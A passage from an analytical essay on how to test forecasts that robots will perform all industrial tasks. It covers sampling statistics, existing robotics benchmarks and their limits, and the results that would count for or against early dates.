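The last version takes about 10,300 machine-hours, or three weeks for 20 robots. A company claiming to have automated industry could manage that, but resetting the jobs would take much longer. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with up to 30 full-time operators that made 5,699 paired comparisons in 41 days, or about 280 attempts a day. At that pace, 620,000 attempts would take six years. However, the operators had to set up a new task for every comparison, whereas in many factory jobs the next part arrives automatically.

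Some jobs don't allow thousands of trials. If repairing a pump takes four hours, 2,995 repairs take nearly 12,000 hours and require as many broken pumps. Evaluators would have to accept a weaker result for such jobs. They could show a success rate above 95% with 59 successful repairs in a row, and trained mechanics may do no better than that.

The trials also have to vary. Three thousand trials with identical plugs on one line are good evidence about that line, but the robot could depend on a feature the plugs share, such as a bright yellow latch.

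### Why no sample can prove "all"

If there is a single task in a catalogue of 6,000 that the system can't do, a random draw of 59 has about a 1% chance of including it. A system that can't do 60 of them, or 1% of the catalogue, would still have a 55% chance of drawing only tasks that it can do. Larger samples help, but the number rises steeply:

| Claim about the 6,000 tasks | Tasks to draw, all passed |
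|---|---|
| At least 95% are within its ability | 59 |
| At least 99% | About 295 |
| At least 99.9% | About 2,360 |
| All of them | 6,000 |

Testing all 6,000 wouldn't settle the question either, because a single O*NET statement can cover very different jobs and new products bring new tasks every year.

After the random draw has measured how much of the catalogue the system covers, sceptics could look for the remaining gaps by nominating another 50 jobs that they expect it to fail. A furnace mechanic who knows which jobs are awkward will find a rare weakness much faster than a random draw will. One failed job would show that this system can't do everything, though a later system might. If mechanics, machinists and electricians kept nominating jobs for a year and the system passed them all, "every industrial task" would be a fair description of what it can do, even without a proof.

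### What existing tests measure

No current test meets this standard, but several meet parts of it.

The assembly task boards from NIST, the American standards institute, are the closest in subject to industrial work. They hold common industrial parts, such as pegs, gears, nuts and electrical connectors, for a robot to fit or remove. Laboratories can build the same board and try the same jobs. Arkhangelskiy groups the boards with contests that standardise the scoring but include no statistics. A developer can also practise on an identical board for months, so a good score is evidence of skill with those parts, not of an ability to learn a new job.

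BEHAVIOR has longer and more varied tasks, although none take place in a factory. A simulated robot moves around a house and does chores that take a person operating it remotely about six minutes on average. Developers get 200 demonstrations per task, and an attempt may last at most 1.5 times as long as the average demonstration. The main score, Q, is based on the share of a task's goals that the robot achieves. Under the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules, organisers run only the top few entries on hidden versions of the tasks.

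He and colleagues scored a Q of 0.615 on that hidden test, compared with 0.26 for the 2025 winner. The system with a 45.4% success rate on the public versions completed 88 of the 100 tasks at least once, so it often failed at chores it could do. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, also did well. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), from a team that came ninth, reports that Astra averaged 0.639 on 14 selected tasks, compared with 0.108 for the team's specialised model. He and colleagues describe another team's trial in which Astra fully completed 37 of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each. The trial averaged more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task, including preparation.

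Developers still know all the contest's tasks in advance, and their robots are tested in the same simulator that produced the demonstrations. A high score could therefore come partly from memorising the surroundings.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) had evaluators at seven institutions invent their own tasks for the same model of robot arm. In each comparison, an evaluator ran two policies in turn from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. The 612 comparisons produced a more accurate ranking than conventional tests at a single site. But a ranking can't show whether a robot is ready for work, because a policy that succeeds 2% of the time will come first if the others succeed 1% of the time.

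RoboChallenge measures success on real robots. It has 30 tabletop tasks, and testers line up the objects with a photograph of the starting position so that every model faces the same scene. In October 2025 the best entry, a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 adapted by the organisers, succeeded in 42.67% of attempts. A volunteer's generalist version of π0.5 managed 17.67%, although part of the gap may be due to who trained each version. Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a page that collects results, lists a newer model, DM0, at 37.3% in February 2026. But developers run their models on their own computers, and Yakefu and colleagues admit that they can't check which model is running or whether a person is helping it.

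RoboColosseum comes closest to the variety that a decisive test would need. Between September and October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared five specialised models and three general ones at 124 sites, including factories, homes and food courts. On tasks that the models had not been adapted to, none had a success rate above 13% in any of six categories of work, such as stacking or using tools. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks that people rated as easy and 0.4% on those they rated hardest.

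The researchers also gave each specialised model 100 demonstrations of 20 tasks and tested it 25 times on each. The best average success rates were 82% to 94% on three types of robot arm, but zero on a humanoid. The team ran these tests at the sites where it had recorded the demonstrations, so they measured how well a model learns a job, not whether it can then do that job elsewhere. Results also varied so much between jobs that testing only one could have been badly misleading. After the same amount of preparation, one model opened a drawer every time but never got a marker pen into its holder, while another never opened the drawer but succeeded with the pen in 88% of attempts.

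Arkhangelskiy's PhAIL measures how much work a robot gets done, which none of these benchmarks does. A robot arm moves batteries, scissors, spoons and towels from one bin to another, and he compares its pace with that of a person operating the same arm remotely. The best model worked at 13.8% of the person's pace, and an operator had to make a safety stop in 4.2% of runs. The person operating the arm took about 10.5 seconds an item, whereas Arkhangelskiy puts an ordinary human pace at about 2.7 seconds. This difference may explain why *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a set of slides about PhAIL, gives a figure of only 5% of human output. The slides also report that the robot needed human help about every four minutes.

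Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the strictest limit on preparation, in a simulated test where a general model keeps only its own notes and code from its five practice runs. The evaluators also tried the dishwasher job with a breakable dish. Laurente-Ticong reports that seven of the nine models broke it at least once, even though the instructions said it was fragile. An industrial test would have to count such damage separately from ordinary failures, because the two affect the cost of a good part so differently.

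| Test | What it controls | What it misses | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST task boards | Identical industrial parts | New jobs, long runs | Depends on the contest |
| BEHAVIOR 2026 | Demonstrations, time limit, hidden versions | Real machines, unannounced tasks | 41.2% for the second-placed team |
| RoboArena | Blind comparison on varied tasks | Reliability, interventions | A ranking only |
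| RoboChallenge | Starting positions on real robots | Which weights the developer runs | 42.67% in October 2025 |
| RoboColosseum without adaptation | Blind comparison at many sites | Long jobs, fixed human standard | 13% or less in every category |
| RoboColosseum with 100 demonstrations | Equal preparation | New sites | 93.6% on a two-armed robot, 0% on a humanoid |
| PhAIL | Output and interventions | All jobs except moving items between bins | 13.8% of a remote operator's pace |
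| Artificial Analysis | Practice time, new scenes | Real machines | 61 of 100 attempts |

### Evidence that could arrive sooner

A decisive test makes sense only when some system has a chance of passing it. Until then, seven kinds of evidence could narrow the range of dates. The thresholds in the table are judgements about what would have to happen by the end of 2028 for each date to be met.

| Evidence by the end of 2028 | Favours about 5 years | Favours about 20 years | Favours longer |
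|---|---|---|---|
| Failures after ten times more data | Fall tenfold on unrelated jobs | Halve | Level off above 1% |
| Success on unseen industrial tasks, without adaptation | Over 80% | 30% to 50% | Under 20% |
| Adding human video to broad robot data | Prevents most failures on contact-rich tasks | Helps mainly with new objects and places | Makes no measurable difference |
| Simulated and real success rates | Within 1 point, even for flexible parts | Same ranking, different rates | Different rankings on contact-rich tasks |
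| Preparation for a new task | Under an hour, with no engineer | A few days | Weeks of engineering |
| Time between interventions | Over 1,000 hours, on several jobs | A few shifts | Minutes or hours |
| Repair of the system's own machines | The system fixes most faults | The system swaps modules built for swapping | People do nearly all of it |

The calculated dates depend most on the slope in the top row, which nobody has published for a broad set of jobs. Researchers could measure it by training one copy of a model on all of the data and another on a tenth of it, then testing both on hidden tasks. If the copy trained on less data fails 10% of the time, the other would fail about 15 times in 300 attempts if ten times as much data halves the failure rate, and about three times if it cuts the rate tenfold. Even a modest experiment could therefore distinguish the two cases.

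Published scores are a poor substitute for these tests. On the 50 tasks that BEHAVIOR used in both years, the ninth-placed team's Q rose from 0.260 to 0.371, but the team had also trained for longer, changed the model and fixed bugs. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* says that robotics has many benchmarks but few up-to-date leaderboards, which makes trends hard to follow.

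To find out what video contributes, researchers have to compare models trained with and without it. Figure did this in its 30-home test, but with a weak baseline. A paper by He and colleagues describes a cleaner experiment on Fast-WAM, a model trained to predict video as well as actions. Removing the video training reduced performance more than stopping the model from generating future frames while it worked. Repeating the experiment on plugs, screws and worn bearings would test the forecast's first premise directly, especially if researchers also trained a third version by spending the same money on robot demonstrations instead of video.

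Simulators can match real-world rankings more easily than real-world success rates. NVIDIA reports that policies rank in much the same order in its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, as they do in RoboArena. But a developer who wants to train a robot to 99.9% success in simulation needs the success rates to match too. At that level the permitted failure rate is 0.1%, so an error of one percentage point is ten times the permitted rate.

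Preparation time is probably the most useful measure for deciding between 5 and 20 years, because it determines how quickly a system could work through thousands of tasks. It currently depends on who chooses the task. Generalist needed about an hour of robot data for each job it selected, while Siemens spent two weeks at its own factory and was still disappointed. An independent group could settle this by giving several developers the same ten unfamiliar jobs and recording how long each took to reach the standard.

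A test of how long a system can work unattended must run for about three times the claimed average time between interventions, without any occurring. If interventions occur at random, a system that falls short of the claim has at most about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of passing. Showing that a system needs help less than once in 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 robot-hours, or six weeks with three robots running continuously. The jobs have to vary, because a robot that only folds napkins could pass this test without being general.

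The last row, on robot repair, deserves more attention than it gets. Robots break often, in ways their makers didn't choose, and repairing them involves diagnosis, cables, screws and awkward access. Yakefu and colleagues had to suspend evaluations while people repaired their cheaper arms, which failed much more often than the industrial models. A company that believed its system could do any industrial task would have good reason to let it maintain the company's own robots. The company could publish the share of breakdowns the robots fixed without people. If that share were still near zero in the early 2030s, it would be hard to reconcile with the earlier dates.

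### What each side should accept

Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg argue that robots lack intelligence, not hardware, while Rodney Brooks blames missing touch and weak hands. Remote control can test these views fairly, because an expert operating the same arm combines the robot's hardware with a human brain. Chen and colleagues used operators with more than 1,500 hours of experience as a human reference for their real-robot tasks. If such operators can route a cable behind a panel almost every time and the best models can't, the hardware is good enough and the models are the limitation. If the operators fail too, Brooks is right about that job. In PhAIL, the person was about seven times as fast as the best model using the same gripper, which supports Hausman and Springenberg's view for moving simple objects, but the result for cables could easily be different.

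Supporters of the forecast should also accept some results as evidence against it. If robots work for customers for several years but barely improve at jobs they have never done, Sergey Levine's flywheel is making them better at their own jobs without making them general. If the best systems in 2031 still need separate weights for each family of tasks, the "one system" part of the forecast becomes doubtful, even if the robots are selling well. And if ten times more data leaves success on unseen industrial tasks below 20%, supporters should give up the early dates rather than ask for another tenfold increase.

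Some results would also count against the sceptics. A robot that could thread new cables through old machines in 2032 as reliably as a mechanic would prove Brooks wrong about dexterity. Adam Karvonen's brass part offers a narrower test. If a general model planned the part from the drawing, set up a lathe it had never used and produced ten good copies without a machinist's help, the lack of data on machining would no longer be a strong reason for doubt. Tom Reed should change his mind if a system learned several trades that nobody had recorded, with a few hours of practice in each.

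Holson has already lost such a bet and conceded it, telling Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible" with cameras and simple grippers. Because he had published the tasks beforehand, nobody could argue later about what he had meant. Both sides could likewise publish the thresholds in the table in advance.

A survey could address the disagreement about how much industrial work gives quick, objective feedback, with no need for a robot. Researchers could draw 300 tasks from O*NET and ask people who do them how soon they know whether the work was good. If the self-driving engineer's figure of 99% held for quick results across industry, about three of the 300 tasks should lack a clear result within, for example, a day. The chance of finding ten or more would be about one in 900, so that result would count heavily against the forecast's premise about feedback. The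 survey would take a few weeks.
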